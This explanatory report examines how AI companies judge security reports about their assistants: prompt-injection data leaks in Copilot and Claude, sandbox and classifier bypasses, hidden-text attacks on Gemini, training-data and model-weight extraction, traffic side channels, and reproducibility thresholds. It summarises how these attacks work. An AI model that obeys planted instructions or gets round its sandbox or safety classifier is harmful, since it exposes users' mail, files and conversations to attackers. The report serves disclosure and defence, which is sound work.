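The Copilot environment Russell used is a sandbox, an isolated space where code can run without reaching anything outside. If a user's commands stay inside it, the sandbox is working as intended. A vulnerability report would need to show that the commands could reach something they shouldn't, such as another customer's files.

PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a failure of that kind in another Microsoft assistant. A malicious Skill, an add-on with instructions for a task, could receive commands from an attacker's server and then send back Outlook mail, SharePoint files and chat history. The ReLeak researchers also got past a sandbox that Microsoft's documentation said blocked outgoing traffic. In both cases, the user relied on a barrier that didn't work, which makes these reports much easier to classify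 than Russell's.

Anthropic had a similar failure in Claude Code. Users could limit which websites the tool's sandbox could contact, but an attacker could bypass the limit. According to SecurityWeek, the flaw had existed since the sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025. A researcher named Guan reported it through Anthropic's bug bounty around April 2026, and Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate. Anthropic says it had found and fixed the flaw before the report arrived, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*. The fix appeared in Anthropic's public code on March 27.

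Guan was unhappy with the outcome, but both sides agreed that the sandbox had failed. When a company makes a specific promise about a product, such as that it will contact only the websites on a list, staff can test whether that is true without deciding how a model should behave.

### A risk that the documentation mentioned

A company's promise is harder to interpret when the company has also warned that the promise might not hold. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude's code environment internet access, limited by default to a short list of websites, mainly for installing software. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a malicious document could still make Claude send a user's private data, such as an earlier conversation, to an attacker.

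Rehberger reported the leak on October 25, 2025. An hour later, Anthropic closed the report as out of scope, saying it considered the leak a model safety issue. In *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger objected: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On October 30, he added that Anthropic had confirmed that such leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. The post attributes the closure to "a process hiccup".

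That explanation is plausible, because Anthropic had accepted a similar report from Rehberger five months earlier. The Embrace The Red post *Claude Code* describes a data leak from the programming tool that he reported on May 26, 2025. Anthropic rated its severity high, at 7.1, fixed it by June 6, and gave it a CVE. So the company already treated at least some leaks caused by prompt injection as vulnerabilities. The October reviewer may have noticed only that the report involved a manipulated model. That mistake was easy to make because Anthropic's policy excluded issues with model prompts and responses.

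Anthropic's documentation had already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to malicious third parties. It advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if they saw it using data unexpectedly. Arguably, a documented risk is a known limitation that users accept when they turn on the feature.

But the warning was general, and Rehberger pointed out that people might reasonably assume this specific setting, the default, was safe because it allowed only a few approved websites. Monitoring is also a weak safeguard if a leak takes only a few seconds, since the user may not notice until the data has been sent. Rehberger also suggested a possible engineering fix, which was to tighten what the environment could connect to. A warning makes sense for a risk that nobody knows how to remove, but it is a poor reason to reject a report that proposes a way to reduce the risk.

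Anthropic evidently came to agree that the leak was in scope despite its warning. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*, the company acknowledged its mistake after public discussion. Rehberger already had an audience, so someone less well known might have waited longer for that acknowledgment.

### What the user agreed to

Rehberger and Anthropic disagreed again in late summer 2026, this time about Auto Mode, a setting that lets Claude Code choose and run tools without asking the user. Rehberger showed that asking Claude Code to summarize a web page could lead to an attacker's code running on the user's computer. He tried three versions of the attack five times each, and they succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

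Anthropic told Rehberger that the behavior was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called Auto Mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". This fits Anthropic's bounty policy, which holds users responsible for some of what happens after they turn on a mode that skips Claude Code's permission dialog.

But Auto Mode had been the default since mid-August, and people who leave a program's default settings alone have agreed to much less risk than people who read a warning and switch off a safeguard. Under Anthropic's position, getting past a permission dialog can also count as a vulnerability while getting past the classifier that replaced it does not, so the company could reduce the number of flaws it counts as vulnerabilities by making the weaker safeguard the default.

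Rehberger doesn't think the classifier is a real security boundary either, and he recommends running programming agents in a sandbox with limited network access. So he and Anthropic seem to agree that Auto Mode cannot guarantee safety. The remaining question is how much protection a company owes people who never change the default.

Google put even more responsibility on the user in September 2025. The security company FireTail had found that an attacker could add invisible text to an email or calendar invitation, and that Gemini, Google's assistant, would read it. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, one researcher's own account, describes Gemini giving a user different information from the normal-looking title of a calendar event on screen. In an example from Cyber Security News, a product review contains a hidden advertisement for a scam website, and an AI summary then shows the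 advertisement to shoppers.

FireTail reported the attack to Google on September 18 and received a "no action" response. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying the attack "can only result in social engineering". TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* says this view places the responsibility on the end user.

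Google's decision is consistent with its treatment of misleading summaries as content issues. The false calendar entry doesn't take anything from the user's account, and the scam works only if somebody believes it. The argument about responsibility is weaker, because people can protect themselves from ordinary social engineering by looking for a strange address or an unlikely request, but they can't see invisible text. The false information also reaches them through Google's own assistant, which they have more reason to trust than a stranger's email.

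FireTail also compared other products and found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, while Grok and DeepSeek did not. This comparison is more damaging to Google than Russell's was to Microsoft, because the hidden text harms someone other than the person who wrote it. The products that resisted appeared to remove the invisible characters, an ordinary programming task that doesn't require changing a model. Google could do the same and still maintain that the flaw was not a vulnerability.

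### How long the repairs took

Accepting a report didn't guarantee a quick fix. The table shows four data leaks that the companies accepted as vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | Company learned of it | Fixed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code data leak | May 26, 2025 | June 6, 2025 | 11 days |
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | Four to five months |
| Reprompt, in Copilot Personal | August 31, 2025 | January 13, 2026 | 135 days |
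| CoSnitch, in Copilot | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | About eight months |

Varonis found both Reprompt and CoSnitch. Reprompt needed one click and could expose a person's location, conversation history and recently used files. It affected the consumer version of Copilot but not the version that Microsoft sells to businesses.

The CoSnitch flaw could leak what a user had told Copilot. If the user had connected Gmail or Google Drive, an attacker could also get emails, passwords mentioned in them, and files. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* adds that an attacker could plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.8 and assigned it CVE-2026-24301. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, according to Security Magazine about eight months after the report.

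These four cases show that a flaw can stay open for reasons other than a dispute over classification. They are too few to prove that Anthropic is faster than Microsoft, and the products also differ. Claude Code is one program that updates itself, and Rehberger had proposed a small change to what it could do without permission. Copilot draws on email, files and chat, so a repair may involve several teams.

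Sometimes a company accepts a report and still can't remove the flaw. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot alter the figures in a report. Copilot would also copy the instructions into the finished file, so that file could affect the next document. Microsoft first had 90 days to respond before publication, and two extensions brought this to 144, according to *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026), a post on Måløy's blog. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* that Microsoft had made two fixes by then, but neither removed the underlying flaw.

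The Word case does not fit neatly into Microsoft's severity table. Wrong figures in a report are a manipulated output, which has no severity of its own, but they are also a loss of integrity. A company that treats everything a model writes as content may overlook an attack that damages a user's files without stealing them. Microsoft did not ignore the Word attack, and Måløy thanks its staff for helping to analyze and mitigate what the post calls vulnerabilities.

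### Which cases become public

These cases are a poor guide to how often companies and researchers disagree, because disputes become public more often than agreements. A researcher whose report is accepted has good reason to wait for the fix before publishing, as Aim did with EchoLeak. When a company declines a report, there is no fix to wait for, and publishing may be the only way to warn users or change the company's mind. FireTail published because Google had decided not to act, according to Cyber Security News.

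Companies can also fix accepted flaws without telling anyone. The sandbox flaw in Claude Code might have attracted little attention if Guan had not objected to how Anthropic handled the report. Flaws on a company's own servers are even easier to miss, because the fix may come with no CVE and no new version for users to install. Confidentiality agreements keep some reports private.

The agreements that become public are mostly about serious flaws. A zero-click leak from a well-known assistant is good publicity for a security company, and both Aim and FireTail offered customers protection against the kinds of attack they had reported. People have little reason to write about a minor leak that a company accepts and fixes in a week. Some researchers presumably also accept a refusal without publishing it, so the public record of disputes is incomplete too.

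The public cases are more useful as evidence of companies' reasoning, because a company often responds to a researcher's public objection with an explanation that would otherwise have stayed in a private ticket. The same bias affects what is known about mistakes. Anthropic corrected its decision on Rehberger's report within five days, but outsiders can't tell how many similar reports it had closed that were never made public.

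## Information leaks, replay and side channels

EchoLeak exposed private files because an assistant obeyed a stranger's email, but an AI service can also leak information without being hijacked. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed subscribers other people's names, email addresses, payment addresses and some credit card details, according to ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards through new bug bounty*. OpenAI temporarily took the chatbot offline. The bug was in ordinary software, and any security team would have recognized it as a vulnerability.

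Companies have a harder time telling a model flaw from a security vulnerability when someone infers a secret from a model's answers or from how quickly a service replies. The inference may be only probably correct. The secret may belong to another customer, to a person whose writing the model was trained on, or to the company itself, and companies treat these cases differently.

### How Microsoft rates inferred secrets

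Microsoft uses its scale for inferred information when someone extracts a secret by using the model, for example by asking it questions. If someone steals the model's weights from a misconfigured storage account, Microsoft applies its ordinary information disclosure ratings instead. The table shows the severity of an inferred leak at each level of confidentiality.

| What somebody infers | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
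|---|---|---|---|
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| A training record, or a sensitive detail of one | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Whether a record was in the training data, or a sensitive property of the whole dataset | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The system prompt | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |

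Microsoft rates stealing a confidential model as more severe than stealing a customer's confidential message. It gives no reason, though a stolen model is a lasting loss to the whole business. The rating for a leaked message also depends on how the attacker gets it. The flaw is Critical if a hidden instruction makes an assistant send the message to the attacker without the user clicking anything, but only Important if the message was another user's input and the attacker gets the model to reveal it. The Copilot bounty makes a similar distinction, paying up to $8,000 for a critical leak by inference, two-thirds of its maximum for critical information disclosure.

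Microsoft counts an inferred leak only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy". An attacker who guesses whether a patient's record was in the training data and is right 51% of the time has learned almost nothing. Microsoft doesn't publish a threshold, and one number would hardly suit every case. An attacker who is 80% sure of a person's diagnosis could do that person real harm, while a copy of a model with a fifth of its weights wrong would probably be useless.

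Extracting a system prompt doesn't count as a vulnerability at any level of confidence. In 2023, though, Microsoft listed prompt extraction among its new vulnerability types. It asked researchers to report scenarios it marked "Not in scope" that year through the product's feedback channel. Google, also in 2023, accepted an extracted prompt only if it contained sensitive information.

Microsoft's current rule is defensible. The model reads the system prompt with the rest of its input and may repeat it, so a developer who puts a password there has made a mistake that hiding the prompt better won't fix. The rule makes no exception for prompts that contain passwords, although someone could presumably still report the exposed password as ordinary information disclosure.

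OpenAI treats leaked reasoning differently from leaked system prompts. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the company may hide that text or show only a summary. OpenAI accepts reports of leaked proprietary reasoning in its safety bounty, so it can pay for them without calling them security vulnerabilities. Both kinds of leak reveal text that the company wanted to keep from the user, and neither exposes another customer's data. The reason for the difference may be commercial, since a competitor could use large amounts of a model's reasoning to train a rival, while a system prompt is short and easy to replace. A leaked system prompt might still qualify for the safety bounty as other proprietary information.

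### Training data from ChatGPT

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports an attack on ChatGPT that recovered more than 10,000 unique passages of the model's training data for about $200. Some outputs contained a real email address or phone number. The team estimated that a larger budget would yield about a gigabyte of training data. They waited 90 days to publish the attack.

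OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers identified memorized text by comparing ChatGPT's output with about nine terabytes of public web text and looking for word-for-word matches at least 50 tokens long. In their strongest test, more than 5% of the output matched. Under earlier testing methods, ChatGPT had appeared to memorize almost nothing.

This check could confirm only text that was already public. Google's 2023 rules excluded public training data, and Microsoft now rates the reconstruction of public records Low, so much of what the team could prove would have counted for little under either policy. But an attack that extracts public text would presumably also extract any private text in the training data, and only OpenAI could check for such text.

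The report might not have qualified for OpenAI's own Bugcrowd bounty either, because the leak consisted of model responses. The team instead sent OpenAI a draft of its paper on August 30, 2023, discussed the details with the company, and published on November 28.

OpenAI had patched the attack by then or soon after, according to Futurism. The team's post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes patching an exploit from fixing a vulnerability. A company can block one way of extracting memorized text while the model still has the text memorized, and someone may find a very different way to extract it.

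Later work supports that warning. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract copyrighted books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. In one run per model, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most of the experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the book.

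Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the novel's text only after a jailbreak, while Gemini and Grok produced it on request. A company that sorted reports by technique would therefore classify the same leak differently depending on the model. Sorting by harm doesn't help the novelist much, because a published novel isn't confidential. Google's 2023 rules excluded reports about copyrighted content and directed them to a separate channel. Such a report could matter more in court. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in two US copyright cases found no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' works.

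Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on September 9, 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Claude's own interface, though Anthropic may have retired it for other reasons. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the extraction still worked on some of the systems.

### Part of a model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues describe a leak that the companies could do more about. For less than $20, the team recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This layer is the set of weights that turns a model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next token. The team also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is how many numbers it passes to that layer. They estimated that recovering the whole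 layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version, but chose not to try because they wanted to keep the weights secure.

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission for the tests and confirmed the results. They agreed to OpenAI's request not to publish GPT-3.5 Turbo's width, and they deleted the data they had extracted. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind or universities, but one worked at OpenAI, so this was not a typical outside report. They also notified every other service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, in case a variation of the attack worked there.

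OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack depended on optional settings offered to programmers, which the companies could restrict without retraining a model. Some defenses, however, would take useful features away from legitimate customers.

Carlini and colleagues found the exact width but recovered the last layer only up to a mathematical transformation, so the finding might not have met Google's 2023 standard of exact extraction. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. The companies still acted before anyone had shown harm to a user.

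### Reading the topic of an encrypted chat

A side channel leaks information through something incidental, such as the timing or size of messages. Encryption hides the words of a chat from an internet provider or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi, but not the size and timing of the pieces in which the answer arrives. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use those patterns to tell what a conversation was about.

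The two Microsoft researchers chose one topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about it, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained software to recognize the topic from the encrypted traffic. Their score combined precision (the share of flagged conversations that were on the topic) and recall (the share of conversations on the topic that the software caught), with 100% meaning perfect detection. The best score was above 97% for 17 of the models and lowest, at 71.2%, for one of Amazon's.

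In the real world, the topic an eavesdropper was looking for would come up much more rarely. McDonald and Bar Or projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on that topic, an eavesdropper could still catch a fifth of the conversations on that topic, with no false alarms, for 17 of the models.

The study is much better evidence that the traffic reveals something than that a government could use it for mass surveillance, because the test was too small to establish the latter. Suppose the software catches a fifth of the conversations on the topic but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 others. Among 100 conversations on the topic and a million others, it would flag 20 correctly and 100 wrongly, so 83% of its alarms would be false. A test with 11,716 unrelated questions can't reliably distinguish that error rate from zero. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection,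 although they found that the attack improved with more training data. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack in the wild.

McDonald and Bar Or began disclosure in June 2025 and write that they notified 28 providers, although the models they tested came from only 11. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, after rating it moderate. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never answered despite repeated messages. The study doesn't name them, so customers of the remaining services can't tell from it whether their provider refused, ignored the report or was still working on a fix.

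The fixes reduce the leak but don't end it. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to disguise the size of each piece. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the detection score from 97.5% to 92.9%. In its public account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft calls the remaining leak on its Azure service "no longer a practical risk". That is more plausible than the small drop suggests, because even a slight rise in false alarms can make a search for a rare topic useless. But Microsoft was judging its own fix, and a better attack could make the leak a practical risk again.

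### Prompts in a shared cache

Some services speed up replies with prompt caching, which saves the work done on one prompt and reuses it when another begins the same way. If customers share a cache, a fast reply may reveal that someone else recently sent similar text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They compared 250 response times from prompts that could benefit from a cache with 250 from prompts that could not. They reported caching only if chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers on at least one model: OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate.

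The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within each customer's organization. OpenAI did the same for GPT-4o mini. Gu and colleagues didn't count this as a vulnerability, because both companies had documented it. An employee might still learn something about an executive's prompt, but an organization that knows about the sharing can give them separate accounts.

A leak between strangers is more serious, but the audit found that an attacker could check a guess about how another customer's prompt began and could not practically reconstruct an unknown prompt. The main tests used prompts of 5,000 tokens, and accuracy fell to chance when prompts were very short. A company that sends the same long document with every request would therefore be more exposed than a person asking a brief question.

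Gu and colleagues told the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days. At least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. Gu and colleagues identify only OpenAI's fix and don't report whether any provider refused or failed to reply. Better documentation is a weak remedy for sharing between strangers, since a customer who reads it can do little except avoid the service.

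The audit also revealed a design detail of an OpenAI model that the company had never published. OpenAI had already restricted the settings used in the 2024 attack, but this detail leaked through response times. Gu and colleagues point out that giving each user a separate cache would protect customers' prompts but would not stop this kind of leak about the model.

### Replay

In a replay attack, an attacker captures part of an earlier exchange and sends it again, and the service accepts it. For example, an AI agent might ask its user to approve a payment, and an attacker who has captured the approval could reuse it to authorize another payment. The failure is in the software that should have rejected the used approval, even if the model behaved perfectly.

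OpenAI's wording doesn't mention replay but covers most cases of it. If a former subscriber could reuse an old access token to get paid features, the report would belong in OpenAI's security bounty, because that is access "beyond authorized permissions". A report of a banned user regaining access the same way would be harder to classify, because ban evasion belongs in the safety bounty.

Microsoft's rules are less favorable to some reporters. Its Copilot bounty pays up to $20,000 for critical flaws in authentication or access control, but Microsoft lists "cookie replay vulnerabilities" among the reports that typically earn nothing. Microsoft doesn't explain the exclusion, but an attacker normally has to steal a login cookie, the small piece of data that keeps a person signed in, before replaying it, so the flaw that needs fixing may be whatever allowed the theft. The case for a reward would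 be stronger if the service let one user's cookie open another user's account.

Replay means reusing something a service relies on to decide who is allowed to do what, such as a captured login token. Sending a known jailbreak again is not replay in this sense, because a prompt isn't proof of permission and anyone may send the same one twice.

### Why uncertain leaks can still count as security flaws

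Most of these leaks involve chance, as jailbreaks do. Whisper Leak gives an eavesdropper only a probability, and the caching audit needed hundreds of measurements. Microsoft still gave Whisper Leak a security rating, and companies changed their services in response to both studies, so randomness alone can't explain why security programs exclude jailbreaks.

One difference between a leak and a jailbreak is that leaked information can be checked against the truth. Researchers can check whether a conversation was about money laundering, and OpenAI could compare the stolen layer with the real one. Researchers can therefore measure how often an attack is wrong, and a company can decide whether the attack is accurate enough to matter. To judge a jailbreak, someone first has to decide whether the model's answer is harmful.

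Besides being accurate, the information has to be something that the company has accepted a duty, or has a strong interest, to keep confidential. Security programs may therefore exclude reports that a model reproduced a Harry Potter book or revealed its system prompt, even though anyone can compare the output with the book word for word and the company can easily confirm that the prompt is real. The book was never secret, and Microsoft doesn't treat the prompt as something it must protect. Another customer's messages clearly qualify. So does a company's own model, which is why a leak can count as a security flaw even if no customer loses anything.

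Where the fix is made also matters. Engineers can fix some leaks by separating caches, disguising message sizes or restricting a setting, without changing what a model has learned. Training-data extraction is the leak least suited to such fixes, and it has proved the hardest to stop. Microsoft still gives it a security rating if the data is confidential, so a flaw doesn't have to be easy to fix to count as a vulnerability.

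This weakens OpenAI's old argument that model safety issues don't belong in a bug bounty because nobody can fix them directly. Companies accepted partial fixes for Whisper Leak, and McDonald and Bar Or expect attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, much as they do with jailbreaks. The stronger argument for treating leaks and model safety issues differently is that a leak breaches confidentiality, which security teams already know how to rate. Still, some providers looked at Whisper Leak and decided not to fix it.

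## Reproducing a flaw when the model answers differently each time

The researchers who audited shared caches could compare hundreds of response times, but a triage team usually starts with one account of behavior it didn't see and must first try to reproduce it. If staff succeed, they can record what the system did, give an engineer a case to work on, and later run the same case to see whether a repair worked. Brown and Jaycox call reproducibility "key" to giving Google's product teams details they can act on. They add that Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce the behavior even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording.

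### Why a prompt works for one person and not another

Staff may fail to reproduce a flaw partly because a model can give a different answer each time. They may also be testing something slightly different from what the reporter used. According to Brown and Jaycox, closely related models in one family can respond to the same request in subtly different ways, so it matters which model the reporter had. Developers also keep tuning their models, and a flaw "may disappear and reappear" as the training changes, so a failed test a month later is weak evidence against the original report.

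The system prompt can differ too. A company may give the same model different standing instructions on its website and in its phone app, and the reporter usually can't see either set. If the reporter used the app and staff test through a direct connection, the model receives different input even when staff type the same words.

Long conversations are especially hard to repeat because each answer becomes part of the input for the next one. Suppose an attack takes ten exchanges, and each succeeds 90% of the time regardless of the others. The whole attack then works about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Staff who resend the reporter's ten messages may also find that the sixth replies to something the model didn't write this time. With a full transcript, they could load the first nine exchanges as recorded and test only the last. That would show whether the final step works, but not how often a conversation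 gets that far.

Results can vary a good deal even when the setup stays the same. *Snyk VulnBench JavaScript 1.0* describes an experiment in which AI models repeatedly searched the same code for vulnerabilities, using the same prompt. The models produced 161 findings that did not match the reference results from Snyk's own scanner. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs, and 22 appeared in all five. Claude's findings that did match the reference were much more consistent, with 134 of 158 appearing in every run. These models were searching for flaws, not under attack themselves, but a triage team that gets one positive result in five attempts has to interpret the same kind of inconsistency.

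Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chasing Shadows* that the characteristics of language models also undermine established standards of reproducibility in academic security research.

### Telling a rare flaw from a mistaken report

Brown and Jaycox write that when Google's staff can't reproduce a report, they don't know whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behavior happens "about once every hundred times" and they should keep trying.

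If a prompt triggers a flaw 1% of the time, and the result of one try doesn't change the chances for the next, the chance of not seeing the flaw in 100 tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Staff would need 299 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Repeated failures to reproduce a flaw make it more likely that the report is mistaken, but only slowly. If staff initially thought a mistaken report and a real flaw that appears in 1% of attempts were equally likely, 100 failures would reduce the probability of a real flaw from 50% to about 27%, which is still too high to ignore if the report concerns stolen email.

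Tries are often not independent, and this can matter more than the number of tries. For example, a flaw might always appear for the 1% of users who have an unusual setting and never for anyone else. The rate across all users is 1%, but staff who test with the ordinary setting could try 10,000 times and see nothing. Repeating a test can overcome the randomness of sampling but can't make up for the wrong setup, so staff sometimes need to ask the reporter for more information before they run more tests.

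### What the companies require

OpenAI's safety bounty requires that when an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent, the behavior be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". OpenAI doesn't say how many tries it counts or under what conditions. The figure applies only to this kind of attack, and OpenAI sets no minimum rate for other harmful actions by an agent.

Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy sets no minimum reproduction rate. Anthropic refuses a reward if a report is "not detailed enough to reproduce the issue", and it requires a working proof of concept. Read literally, the first condition is about the quality of the report, so a careful account of a leak that happens 5% of the time could qualify if staff tried often enough to reproduce it. The rule on duplicates is stricter because staff must be able to "fully" reproduce the first report. Anthropic doesn't explain what "fully" means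 for an intermittent flaw.

Anthropic's separate program for jailbreaks avoids some of these difficulties. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that "reliably elicits" forbidden answers, again without giving a number. But it gives every participant the same questions and access to the same protected model, so a reporter and a reviewer are less likely to test different things. They could still test different versions of the model if Anthropic updates it between the discovery and the check, since participants always get the latest version.

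In a 2025 study, Piao and colleagues quoted Meta as excluding AI issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced". As of April 2026, the language-model paragraph in Meta's scope rules asked for reports of privacy or security issues, including leaks of training data, and did not repeat that condition. The same rules excluded some mobile app crashes that people can't reproduce on recent devices and software. Meta may still turn down AI reports that it can't reproduce.

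Meta can also pay less for an unreliable attack rather than reject it. Its *Payout guidelines* set a maximum reward for each kind of flaw and let staff deduct money for mitigating factors. The guidelines don't list a low success rate among those factors, but Meta considers how easy a flaw is to exploit when it sets a reward.

Piao and colleagues recorded lack of reproducibility five times across the industry as a reason for excluding AI flaws, compared with eight times for insufficient impact. They also found four cases in which reproducibility or a strong proof of concept could justify an exception for a flaw otherwise out of scope. One Microsoft definition they quote describes an altered input as one that produces "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Taken literally, this would exclude a picture that fooled a model nine times out of ten.

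### What a 50% threshold measures

The result of a test under OpenAI's rule depends heavily on the number of tries. Suppose staff try an attack ten times and accept it if it works at least five times. An attack with a long-run success rate of 40% would have about a 37% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 60% would have about a 17% chance of failing. With 100 tries and a pass mark of 50, both errors become rare. The table assumes independent tries. Its last column shows the chance that an attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once.

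| True success rate | Passes with 5 of 10 | Passes with 50 of 100 | Attacker succeeds at least once in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost never | Almost never | 10% |
| 10% | 0.2% | Almost never | 65% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% | 99% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% | Over 99% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% | Over 99% |

A threshold saves the company work, which matters when reports arrive in large numbers. Elastic, a software company, says in *Agents vs. agents* that its bounty program received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. An overwhelmed team can't test every claim 299 times. Under a 50% rule,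 the reporter has to make the attack reliable before submitting it, so the company receives a test case that usually works within a few tries.

Automation weakens this argument somewhat. Elastic built an AI system that triages reports for about $2 each and agrees with human decisions 85% of the time. That price doesn't include repeating an attack on an AI agent hundreds of times, but a script could do that too, leaving staff to spend their time on the results.

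The rule is also a poor measure of risk when an attacker can try again. An attack that works 40% of the time falls short of OpenAI's threshold, but if an attacker sends three such emails, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%, assuming the attempts are independent. If a flaw's rate is 1% across a million exposures, it will occur about 10,000 times on average, even if the exposures aren't independent. The blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that triage teams should ask whether an attack works often enough to be worthwhile for "an attacker who can attempt it at scale".

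Attackers can't always retry freely, though. A failed attack might show the victim a strange message, and the victim might then report it or stop using the assistant. An attack that needs the victim to open a new document every time also gets fewer chances than one that arrives by email. A low success rate does reduce the danger in such cases.

A company could take this into account by setting its threshold for a series of tries. If it thought an attacker could send 20 emails before anybody noticed, it could accept any attack with at least a 50% chance of working once in those 20. Each email would then need about a 3.4% chance of working, and staff would need 87 tries for a 95% chance of seeing an attack with that rate work at least once. But the company would have to estimate the number of emails separately for each product, and reporters couldn't easily predict its estimate. OpenAI's rule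 is cruder but gives reporters a clear target.

That target also means that someone whose attack works 20% of the time has to strengthen it before OpenAI will pay, which delays the report and creates a more dangerous attack. The 50% rule is therefore a reasonable condition for a reward but a poor test of whether to fix a flaw. OpenAI could decline to pay for a leak that happens 40% of the time and still repair it, but it didn't specify in the program's announcement whether it would.

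A reporter whose finding is wrongly rejected can also lose more than the reward. In its *Hacker Plus Program*, Meta tracks participants' signal-to-noise ratio and has a category for reports that don't describe a valid security issue. Somebody who honestly reported a flaw that appears in 1% of responses might lose standing because it happened not to appear when staff checked.

### Checking a fix

A flaw that was rare before a repair is also hard to check afterwards. If it occurred 1% of the time, 100 clean tries would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because an unchanged model would produce the same result about 37% of the time. If it occurred half the time, an unchanged model would produce five clean tries in a row only about 3% of the time. This is another practical argument for a high threshold, since a company then needs few tries to verify its fixes for the flaws it accepts.

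If the flaw didn't appear in 299 tries, staff could be 95% confident that its rate was now below 1%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, they would need 2,995 tries without the flaw. Even at 0.1%, the flaw would occur about 1,000 times in a million exposures, so a company with a very popular product might need far more tries.

Measuring a partial improvement takes even more work. Suppose a developer retrains a model and the true rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, staff would need roughly 4,700 tries on each version. That is feasible for a short prompt and a script, but much less so for an agent that browses websites for several minutes on each try.

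Staff should also keep testing the old version, if they still have it. A flaw can disappear after an unrelated change in training, so a clean result on the new version doesn't show that the repair worked. If the old version still fails under the same conditions and the new one doesn't, the repair is a more likely explanation. Outsiders often can't make this comparison because the company has withdrawn the old version.

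These numbers apply only to the wordings that staff test, and a paraphrase may still trigger the flaw. Trying each of 300 wordings ten times would give a better picture than trying one wording 3,000 times, although repeated tries of the same wording are not independent evidence about other wordings.

Engineers can avoid much of this work if the fix is in the software around the model. Suppose an assistant occasionally follows an attacker's instruction to send private files to an unapproved address, and engineers add a check that blocks the message. They can test the check like ordinary software by replacing the model with a simple program that tries to send the forbidden message every time. The model may still follow the attacker's instruction 1% of the time, but engineers don't need to wait for that to happen to test the check.

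Outside researchers may also discover that a fix has failed. Meta says it may pay for a later report showing that a vulnerability it already evaluated remains. This gives researchers a reason to retest old flaws, which is especially useful for models because a new version may bring back behavior that an earlier fix suppressed.

### What a useful report records

The blog post on tianpan.co suggests asking the reporter for the prompt or other input, the model version and configuration, the success rate over a stated number of tries, and a transcript or log of at least one full success. The configuration includes the temperature, what is known of the system prompt, and the tools the model could use. The post recommends at least 20 tries and gives the example of a reporter who claims 12 successes in 50 tries.

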